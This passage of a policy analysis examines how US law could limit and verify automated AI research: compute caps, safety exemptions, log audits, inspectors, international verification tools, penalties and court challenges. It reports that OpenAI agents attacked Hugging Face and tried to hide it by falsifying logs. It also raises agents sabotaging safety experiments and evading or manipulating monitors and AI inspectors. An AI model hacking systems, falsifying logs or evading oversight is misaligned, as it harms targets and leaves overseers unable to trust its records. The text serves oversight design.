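The loss to research could still have been larger than 2 per cent, since researchers presumably had reasons to prefer Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much a chip used for another model contributed to progress compared with one used for Astra, but if it contributed half as much, research output would have fallen by about 14 per cent.

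The data also cover only one week and part of the company's research. Most of the Astra computing power between 20 July and 6 August went to testing new safeguards, so some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. Some of the rise elsewhere may have come from work resuming after the July shutdown. The evidence supports little more than OpenAI's description of the pattern as "consistent with substitution".

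Whether substitution defeats a limit depends on the limit's purpose. OpenAI wanted to keep a model with dangerous skills out of insecure environments, and moving researchers to other models did not undermine that aim. If a legislature wanted to slow the whole field, the same restriction would have achieved very little. A limit on one activity has the same weakness, because a company forbidden to let agents run experiments overnight could use the idle chips to generate training data or train a larger model.

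The two restrictions suggest that a limit on pace has to cover either something all the research shares, as the July shutdown did, or the total amount of computing power. Broad limits constrain research more, but they also stop useful work. A narrower limit could specify where the freed chips may go, as IFP recommends. OpenAI similarly wrote that discussions about pace should also cover how best to use computing power subject to new controls.

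### Can safety research be exempt?

Any limit strict enough to constrain automated AI research also threatens automated safety research, work that might make the limit unnecessary. Exempting safety research could solve this, but it would give companies a strong incentive to label other work as safety research.

If safety receives 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research, as Anthropic reported for one week of July, a law that halves the rest would cut the total by 44 per cent. If the company relabels a quarter of the restricted work as safety, the total would fall by only 33 per cent. Much of that relabelling might be honest. OpenAI's alignment work includes stopping models from exploiting flaws in the systems that grade them, which makes a model safer but also makes its training more effective. A company could reasonably tell an inspector that such a project is both safety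 and capabilities research.

Some safety research is itself dangerous. Companies run hacking tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, to learn how dangerous their models are. A general exemption for safety research would cover these tests. And if agents might sabotage safety experiments, as Clymer and colleagues fear, it would be a mistake to stop checking the agents' work on safety research.

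OpenAI's response in August is a better example to follow. Many Astra projects had to wait until the company could move them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work received priority but still had to meet the new security requirements.

A law could do the same by reserving computing power for safety projects outside the cap, while holding them to the same monitoring, waiting periods and comprehension audits as other research. This allowance could be based on what the company spent on safety before the law, with room to grow. Once it ran out, the company would gain nothing by relabelling more work as safety research. A regulator could raise the allowance for a company that published its results or shared them with rivals, since the public benefits more from a safety method that every developer uses than from one that stays inside a single company.

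## Checking compliance within companies and between countries

A company that relabels restricted work as safety research will not be caught unless someone compares the label with the computations its chips ran. Disclosure rules also need independent checks, because a regulator that only reads companies' reports cannot tell which are honest.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and a legal cap of 20 per cent on autonomous research. It reports 20 per cent, but the true share is 35 per cent. It also reports that staff review a fifth of its agents' output, when they review a tenth. An outsider could discover either lie in several ways, though each has gaps in what it can detect.

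### Records of computing power and code

The software companies use to schedule jobs on their chips can log who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. This developer's chips supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so an inspector can compare the logged total with that figure to see whether any jobs are missing. Electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices help reveal chips that the company left off its list.

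In this case the total is correct, but every day the company records 360,000 chip-hours of agents' experiments under the names of the researchers who supervise them. A rule could prevent this by requiring every agent to have its own account, so that the log shows whether an agent or a person started each job. The company would then have to falsify the logs as well as the report, which would probably involve more people.

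Agents may also falsify logs without being asked. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity this way, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Logs are therefore good evidence only if neither the agents nor their supervisors can edit them.

Code-review records show who approved each change, when, and with what comments. They can expose impossible claims, such as a claim of careful review by someone who approved 120 changes in an hour, an average of 30 seconds each. But the records cannot prove that anyone read the changes carefully, and they miss work that never goes through code review, which may include one-off scripts, training settings and the data that one model writes for the next.

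### Sampling the work and questioning staff

An inspector can also read a sample of the agents' work, provided that the inspector draws it from the complete log and the company has no say in the selection. Sampling quickly exposes false averages. If staff really reviewed a fifth of the agents' outputs, a random sample of 100 should include about 20 reviewed ones, and the chance of finding ten or fewer would be below 1 per cent. This company's true rate is a tenth, so the most likely result is ten.

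A simple random sample of jobs is poor at finding a single hidden project, but the inspector can do better by sampling jobs in proportion to the computing power they use. If the project is one job among 100,000 but uses 1 per cent of all chip-hours, 300 draws have about a 95 per cent chance of selecting it. The inspector still has to recognise what the job is for.

Interviews can help inspectors check whether the people named in the job log did the work themselves. The inspector picks a job from the log and asks the person named on it why they ran it and what they learned. A researcher who cannot answer may have lent their name to an agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which use a more demanding version of this test. However, inspectors learn only what staff know and are willing to say, and managers can coach staff beforehand. Answers are harder to rehearse when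 inspectors question people separately about particular jobs instead of company policy.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no inspector would think to ask about, such as an undeclared cluster or an instruction to relabel jobs. Under ARI's plan, the law would protect staff who disclose violations, and a disclosure could lead to a "for-cause" examination, which a regulator opens because of a specific suspicion.

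How much protection staff get depends on the wording. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report "severe risks, safety failures, critical safety incidents, or violations of law". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint defines none of these precisely enough for a court to decide a retaliation case. "Violations of law" seems the clearest of the four. If a statute makes it illegal to file a false report, an engineer who exposes one doesn't have to prove that the falsehood was dangerous.

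An engineer alarmed by fast but lawful automation has a weaker claim. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would help because it also covers dangers to public safety, public health and national security, according to Fist and colleagues. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Automation also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. If 200 people supervise work that once took 2,000, each of them sees a smaller share of it. If AI agents also compile the company's reports, a figure could be false without any employee knowing.

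### Resident examiners

The Federal Reserve assigns standing teams of supervisors to the largest American banks. ARI wants a similar team to examine each frontier developer's safety practices, while other federal staff test the models. The two complement each other, since tests may show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners may find that the company never ran a test it was supposed to run. Fist and colleagues would also place CAISI staff inside the companies, mainly so that the government learns early about major research projects and internal deployments.

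A resident examiner can ask about a strange log entry on the day it appears, while people still remember the reason for it. But a small team cannot follow tens of thousands of agents, and it may come to sympathise with the people it sees every day or hope to work for them. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict moves between examiner and developer jobs. Those restrictions will make hiring harder because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, almost everyone with the right expertise has worked at a frontier laboratory.

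### What financial audits can and cannot teach

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball imagines a country without auditors where the law requires Walmart to publish its accounts. The public would have the numbers but no good reason to trust them. He thinks the California and New York laws are in roughly that position, since companies must disclose their safety policies but nobody routinely checks whether they follow them.

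In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and within a day an advocacy group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's law. No trusted body existed to interpret the ambiguous parts of OpenAI's policy, so people argued about them online.

Ball wants private expert organisations, overseen by the federal government, to verify companies' safety claims. He thinks private bodies would recruit experts and use technology better than a government office could. The scheme might not need a statute, because insurers could refuse to cover developers that had not passed verification. Ball discloses that he advises an AI insurance start-up and holds a small stake in it.

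By his rough estimate, an audit costs a public company less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on average. At that rate, a developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold would pay less than $500,000. That may be too little to fund a team that has to learn an entire research system and then keep up with changes to it.

The comparison with financial auditing is weakest on evidence. A financial auditor can check a company's cash against its bank's records and its sales against what customers paid. An experiment inside a laboratory has no counterparty, so nearly every record of it comes from the company being audited. Accountants also have agreed principles to audit against, but there is no agreed way to measure the share of research that agents do.

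Ball expects AI verification to differ from accounting, and he lists several ways it could fail. Its cost could keep new companies out of the market. Verifiers could become too lenient, or join the industry in lobbying for rules that discourage newcomers. Verification could also become box-checking.

### Who should choose the auditor

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and every frontier developer would have to hire one to audit it regularly. Unlike Illinois's auditors, these organizations would also judge whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risks and, if not, what it should change.

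The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the introduced bill would make them binding. The two introduced the Frontier Act in July, and Trahan was still working on audit requirements for it in November.

Binding recommendations would make the audits much stronger, but they would also give a company more reason to hire whichever licensed auditor asked for the least. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for having the audited company hire and pay its auditor. The institute also notes that the blueprint's annual audit would test whether a company followed its framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. A regulator could check both if the company filed an unredacted copy.

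The Institute questions whether private auditors are needed. The US government uses them to assess cloud services because there are too many services for officials to assess directly. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might start sooner and stay more independent than private auditors.

ARI would also have federal examiners do all the work at first, because no healthy market in private verification exists. Once the regulator certified that there were enough capable private verifiers for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would hire one, and the government would examine the developer too. Later, two private verifiers could do most of the examinations, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Federal examiners would always do some examinations themselves, so that they could still reproduce and criticise the private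 firms' work.

ARI would have the government decide whether a company's framework is adequate, however large the private market grew, because that judgement helps to set the next round of standards. It would leave to the private market only the more routine question of whether a company follows its framework, since it expects officials to run short of time before competence.

ARI also tries to make verifiers less financially dependent on the developers they audit. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In a small market, this cap would need to be set carefully. A verifier that earned all its revenue in equal parts from five developers would get 20 per cent from each, so a 10 per cent cap would force it to find other business.

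There is a strong case for starting with government examiners to check research automation. Private auditors work best when they can apply a settled standard, and someone still has to develop one here. Ball is right that governments struggle to recruit experts, but private verifiers would compete for the same few people.

### Evaluators embedded by agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic planned to give its evaluators employee-level access, which would let them see most of the records described above.

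METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best indication of what such evaluators could learn. It took eleven weeks, so it must have begun by 20 August, before the pledge. METR also published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI made its pledge. The two projects are good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates, but weaker evidence that a company will keep cooperating when the findings are embarrassing.

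The redactions in METR's assessment point to another limit. If Anthropic can withhold the most informative evidence from the public, an evaluator who discovers a false claim may be unable to prove it. A statute could let evaluators take unredacted findings to a regulator and require a company to explain itself to that regulator before ending their access. A voluntary pledge provides these protections only if the company chooses to include them.

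### Why automated research is harder to see than a training run

A large training run might keep 50,000 chips busy for 90 days, which comes to 108 million chip-hours. A single job that large would be hard to hide from anyone with access to the data centre. Agents could use the same amount of computing power on 108,000 experiments, each taking 100 chips for ten hours. Researchers have always run experiments of that size. A company could spread them over several sites, stop them when an inspector arrived and restart them later.

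The agents are just as hard to detect. The work a chip does when a model plans its successor looks much like the work it does when a model answers a customer's question, because both produce text. An inspector can measure how much computing power a company uses without learning what it was for. As an extreme example, Fist and colleagues think an agreement that allowed reinforcement learning only for making models better aligned with human intentions may be impossible in principle to verify. A rule that depends on whether a person or an agent thought of an experiment would be hard to verify for the same reason.

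Inside a company, an examiner can partly solve this problem by reading the instructions the agents received. Foreign governments would rarely get that access, because the instructions contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

### Tools for checking another country

Domestic rules may not need new technology to check compliance, since companies that break them can be taken to court. Under an agreement between countries, each side has a reason to claim that it is complying while it continues the restricted work. Fist and colleagues describe four tools that could let rivals check each other's data centres without seeing everything in them.

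| Tool | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Meters record a data centre's electricity use. Training often causes large, coordinated peaks, while running finished models tends to use less power more evenly. | An operator could disguise one kind of work as the other or tamper with the meters |
| Chip-based attestation | Secure hardware in the chip vouches for facts about the code it is running | Today's chips can vouch for only a few facts |
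| Spot checks of computation | An automatic system re-runs a small sample of jobs and compares the results with what the operator declared | A job can match its declaration without revealing its purpose |
| Trusted AI inspector | An AI system reads secret records, answers a narrow question such as whether a breach occurred, and then has its memory wiped | The other side could plant material that manipulates the inspector |

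Power meters and spot checks would be useful for an agreement that banned large training runs. For a limit on automated research, the AI inspector is the most promising of the four, because it could read what the agents were told to do and what they did. It may also be the easiest to fool. Fist and colleagues expect a constant contest between inspectors and evaders, and recommend using several tools and checking whether their results match.

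None of these tools is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on verifying how others use AI chips, and most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. Early evidence suggests that training may be easy to distinguish from other work when the operator is not hiding anything, but verification matters least in that case. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output would reveal no secrets, but this method is still far too slow for frontier models.

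The tools also work only in data centres that inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would have to use satellite images, heat sensing and records of chip sales to look for the others. They would have to search third countries too, because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power abroad.

### The plan for a verification consortium

IFP, where Fist and colleagues work, wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium. No organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready by the time governments need them. The consortium would decide which facts about computing governments should be able to verify and by when, then pay technical teams to build the tools.

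Hardware is a large part of the cost. An advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. The consortium would ask companies to donate equipment, which it would then share among researchers. It would also coordinate the building of a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify the work, to test whether the separate tools function together at a reasonable cost.

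The plan includes a contest in which several teams, such as national AI institutes and companies, would each receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one. This would test the tools against people trying to evade them, though Fist and colleagues admit that a contest cannot match the effort a major intelligence service would make.

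American leadership in developing the tools could make other governments less willing to trust them. Fist and colleagues would ideally involve those governments, but they put speed first. China, however, would have little reason to install a meter or an AI inspector designed by its main rival unless its own experts could take it apart.

Until such tools exist, a reliable international agreement would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

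### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. A separate channel is meant to help them calm serious incidents. In its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

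*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to continue it in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Anyone building on the dialogue would need to confirm whether the session took place and what the governments agreed.

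Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions no plan to verify what either country does. In August, Fist and colleagues had recommended that the two governments use their talks to discuss which verification tools they would accept and to develop shared guidelines for managing the risks of automated research.

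An incident channel provides much less assurance than verification, because each government decides what to tell the other, but it could still matter for AI research. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the incidents could include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel was likely to be used if an agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country.

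Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese hospital in July instead of Hugging Face, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had identified the agents. Even then, Washington might not have known about the attack unless OpenAI had a duty to report it.

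## Enforcing the rule and defending it in court

A company that stays silent about an incident has little to fear unless someone can find out and penalize it. No federal agency is now responsible for enforcing a disclosure duty or a research limit on frontier developers. Congress would have to create that power, and companies could challenge it in court.

### Which agency would enforce it

CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot demand documents or issue fines. Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The executive branch set it up and can therefore reorganise it without anyone else's approval.

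The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to do much the same, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress must still appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending. The draft also had CAISI write guidelines, but companies would not have had to follow them.

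IFP would give CAISI 184 staff along with its $84 million, and calls this a minimum. If half the staff were divided among five developers, each developer would have about 18 examiners. If each comprehension audit took two examiners a week, each group of 18 could complete about 450 a year, five times the 90 that were enough to catch a 5 per cent failure rate in the earlier example. That budget could therefore support serious inspection, if CAISI could hire the people.

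Authority is the harder problem. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. CAISI would also sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise computing power for safety teams. None of this would let CAISI compel a company to do anything, and the contracts could make it reluctant to accuse a company whose safety research it was paying for.

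That is one argument for a separate regulator. Khanna has called for an agency similar to those for nuclear energy and aviation, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought its promotional role had weakened its regulation. An AI agency with "advancing innovation" in its name is open to the same criticism.

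But a new agency takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it inherited staff and powers from existing regulators. ARI leaves open whether one body should do all the work, perhaps using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, or the Department of Commerce should lead several agencies. A sensible first step would be to give Commerce the power to demand records and seek penalties, with CAISI as its technical arm. Congress could move the enforcement staff to a separate agency later.

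### Penalties for false and missing reports

Suppose a developer discovers that nobody reviewed most of its agents' work last quarter, and the law would fine it $10 million for admitting this or $50 million if it were caught lying. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, lying costs an expected $5 million, half the cost of admitting the lapse. If the admission carries no fine, lying costs more at any chance of discovery. This is why ARI's rule penalizes knowingly false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure alone.

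Under ARI's plan, an honest report of a problem can lead to stricter reporting obligations, affect the judgment of whether the company has followed its own safety framework, and influence the next round of standards. Those consequences are reasonable, because a regulator that learned of a serious problem and did nothing would be useless. But the penalty for lying then has to outweigh those consequences as well as the embarrassment of reporting the problem.

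Fines in existing law are far too small for that. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.006 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on providers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

The right size for a fine depends on how much a company gains by lying and how likely it is to be caught. If an honest report would cause a delay that costs the company $100 million, and a false one has a one in five chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $500 million to deter lying. A daily penalty can reach that total without putting so large a sum in the statute. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI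 Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At the lower rate, a false report would have to go uncorrected for 250 days to cost $500 million. Better inspection can also reduce the fine needed, since doubling the chance of discovery halves it.

Besides fining companies, the law could hold individuals responsible. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and a statute could require that officer to certify the quarterly figures, as chief executives certify company accounts. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is already a crime, but it would be hard to prove that the officer knew the figures were false, particularly if AI agents compiled them. A civil penalty for reckless errors would not require that proof, and ARI's protection for companies that find and correct their own mistakes in good faith would keep the penalty from punishing carelessness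 too harshly.

Enforcement may be slow because the regulator would probably have to prove its case in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must take fraud cases seeking civil penalties before a jury, and a penalty for false AI reports would be similar.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when the government makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. They are much stricter outside that category. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion.

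Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California are the most worrying for a drafter. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and other controversial material. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and California agreed in a settlement the next year not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the companies would still have had to form an opinion about those harms and write it down for the state.

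A duty to report the share of computing power that agents use is easier to defend in court, because it requires only a number from a log. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the child-safety assessments at issue in *NetChoice*. The government could argue that the danger is more serious and that developers are describing their own products, and a court might agree. The decision is still a reason to require factual reports instead of assessments where the facts are sufficient.

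Confidential federal filings are easier to defend in court than public reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected a fund manager's objection to reporting its holdings, noting that only the regulator would see the information at issue. ARI's quarterly filings fit that precedent quite well. But the one category ARI would summarise for the public covers safety, evaluation and oversight, where the reports come closest to opinion. A summary giving the percentage of outputs that staff examined would probably survive a challenge. If a company had to announce that its oversight was not "meaningful", however, it could cite *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), in which the same court rejected a rule making firms say that their products had not been found "conflict free".

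### Code and research as protected speech

Limits on research raise a different problem, because computer code can be speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that a mathematician did not need a government licence to publish encryption source code. That opinion is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands.

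That protection is weaker when the government regulates what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but treated the order as a limit on the program's function and applied a less demanding test.

On that reasoning, a cap on the chips available to agents and a 90-day wait before a new model works on its successor should both be fairly safe in court, because they restrict the operation of machines and leave researchers free to write and publish. A rule requiring a licence to publish a training method would be much more likely to be struck down, since courts are especially hostile to requiring permission before speech.

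The wording of a limit also affects how well it would hold up in court. Developers would probably argue that a limit on research restricts speech, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. That argument has some force against a ban on research "aimed at self-improvement," because the ban singles out a subject, but not against a rule covering any training run above a certain size. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether running an experiment is protected, so neither side can be confident how a court would rule on an outright ban.

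### Trade secrets and vague wording

Trade secrets can count as property, and the government must pay when it takes property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that Monsanto gave federal officials to register pesticides. Disclosing the data later could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality, but not if Monsanto had submitted the data knowing that officials might release it.

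If drafters want the regulator to publish confidential figures after a delay, or early in an emergency, the statute should therefore say so from the start. Promising secrecy and later changing the rule would give companies the kind of claim Monsanto had. Even then, the usual federal remedy is compensation, which wouldn't necessarily stop publication. States have less freedom to publish. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

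Vagueness is mainly a danger for prohibitions. A law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and in *FCC v. Fox* (2012) the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the FCC had changed its indecency policy without warning them. Under *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), courts tolerate more uncertainty in economic rules with civil penalties than in criminal ones, and requiring that the offender acted knowingly makes a rule easier to defend. Congress can also authorise a regulator to define terms and answer companies' questions in advance.

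A criminal ban that depends on a phrase such as "without human input" is the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because an engineer cannot tell whether pressing the start button counts as enough input. The offences reported for Khanna's bill are somewhat easier to defend. Disabling a containment system is a recognisable act, and the deployment offence requires knowledge, though "unauthorized system" would need a precise definition. A duty to publish opinions about risk is the next most vulnerable, particularly in California. A duty to report logged figures confidentially, with civil penalties for lying, is the least vulnerable.

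### Which state laws would survive

Congress can override state laws, but a president cannot do so by order alone. Trump signed an order against state AI rules in December 2025. The next month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended it to Congress by arguing that a patchwork of laws favours large companies that can afford to comply (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). That argument is weaker against laws that apply only to the largest developers. Companies could also claim that a state is regulating interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork standards in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

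A federal statute is a more serious threat to the state laws. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws. ARI would reach a similar result by letting compliance with a federal duty satisfy a state duty if the federal duty covers the same conduct and gives at least as much protection.

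A federal report within 72 hours would satisfy California's 15-day rule for the same incident. Illinois's annual audits would remain in force if federal law required no audits. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a quarterly federal inspection protects people better than an annual state audit. Congress could reduce the litigation by comparing duties one at a time and naming the agency that decides.

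If Congress passed a weak reporting law that preempted stronger state laws, the public could get less information than before. A drafter should settle the preemption clause early, since a company might accept a federal duty mainly to escape the state ones.

### Preventing capture and political abuse

A regulator with the power to halt research could favour the companies it knows, or a president could use that power against companies that displease him. IFP warns against creating an apparatus that concentrates power in a small set of companies. But companies may face interference even without a formal power to halt research. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria, and ARI presents its blueprint as a replacement for such ad hoc decisions.

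The Department of Commerce, which several bills would put in charge, has faced questions about its independence. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, its agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The department said it had followed proper procedure. Even if it did, a company with billions of dollars at stake will try to influence the official who decides.

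ARI's main safeguard, court review of emergency orders, protects a company that the government treats unfairly. It does little for the public if the government protects a favoured company by doing nothing, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Setting fixed deadlines for examinations and sending Congress copies of reports would help more against that kind of abuse. An agency's legal independence is also limited, because *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) held that the president can dismiss the single director of a powerful agency at will.

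ARI also restricts how far officials can loosen the rules. They could add new risks to the list but not remove the original ones, and each round of standards must leave the public at least as safe as the last. The regulator would use its own judgement instead of averaging industry practice, so that companies couldn't keep standards low by promising little. These limits could also make a mistaken standard hard to relax.

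The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each part first. A sunset clause forces legislators to reconsider a power they might otherwise leave in place, but it can also end a programme that still has support. In July 2023, federal authority over security at high-risk chemical plants lapsed because Congress did not renew it in time, and inspectors had to stop inspections. For AI, the emergency powers could expire sooner than the reporting duty, because the powers are easier to abuse and the reports would help Congress decide whether to renew them.

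### The political position in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers voluntary safeguards. *United States*, Tam's summary of a Baker McKenzie post, contrasts the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the binding duties in state law. Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that withdrew would face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

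According to Common Dreams, Speaker Johnson has argued that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand the technology. He may be right, but that is a better reason for a regulator to hire experts than for having no rule. Johnson will lose control of the House agenda in January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

Trump will keep his veto. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, while overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill that Trump was willing to sign would need four Republican senators. Overriding his veto would take 11, plus about 31 House Republicans, based on Lau and colleagues' count of 259 Democratic House seats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that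 winning enough votes for an override might mean weakening the rules until they were not especially useful.

A reporting requirement has better prospects than a ban. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protections might attract very large majorities. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed a bill on testing for nuclear and biological threats, though it could pass without mentioning AI research automation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

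From January, congressional committees can subpoena companies' figures on automated research without the president's agreement, and Democrats have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A subpoena would produce information about only one company at one time, while a statute could require comparable reports every quarter. But that information would help legislators learn which figures are worth requiring.

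A committee devoted to AI could take on that work. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one drawn from both chambers, specifically because of the danger from automated AI research. Congress could create it by a resolution that doesn't go to the president. The think tank published its proposal in November, after several senators made similar requests. According to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a Senate committee to coordinate work now spread across panels on security, energy, finance and other subjects. His letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed powers.

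The main opposition comes from people who would lose influence. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, and some incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a House version. They have a fair argument, because a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards in a 2024 report, but no major safety law followed. Another panel that could only hold hearings might well have the same result, so the powers to issue subpoenas and send bills to the floor matter more than what the panel is called.

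Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he would support a joint committee, which his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had backed.

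## How these rules compare with a pause in AI development

Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, so the new Congress may have to choose between regulating AI research automation and halting frontier development. "Pause" now refers to several different proposals. Some would ban one kind of AI permanently, and others would stop large training runs until certain conditions are met. Two of the best known, the Pacing the Frontier letter and Amodei's September essay, would not halt anything now.

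### Calls for a halt, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk founded a competing AI company the same year.

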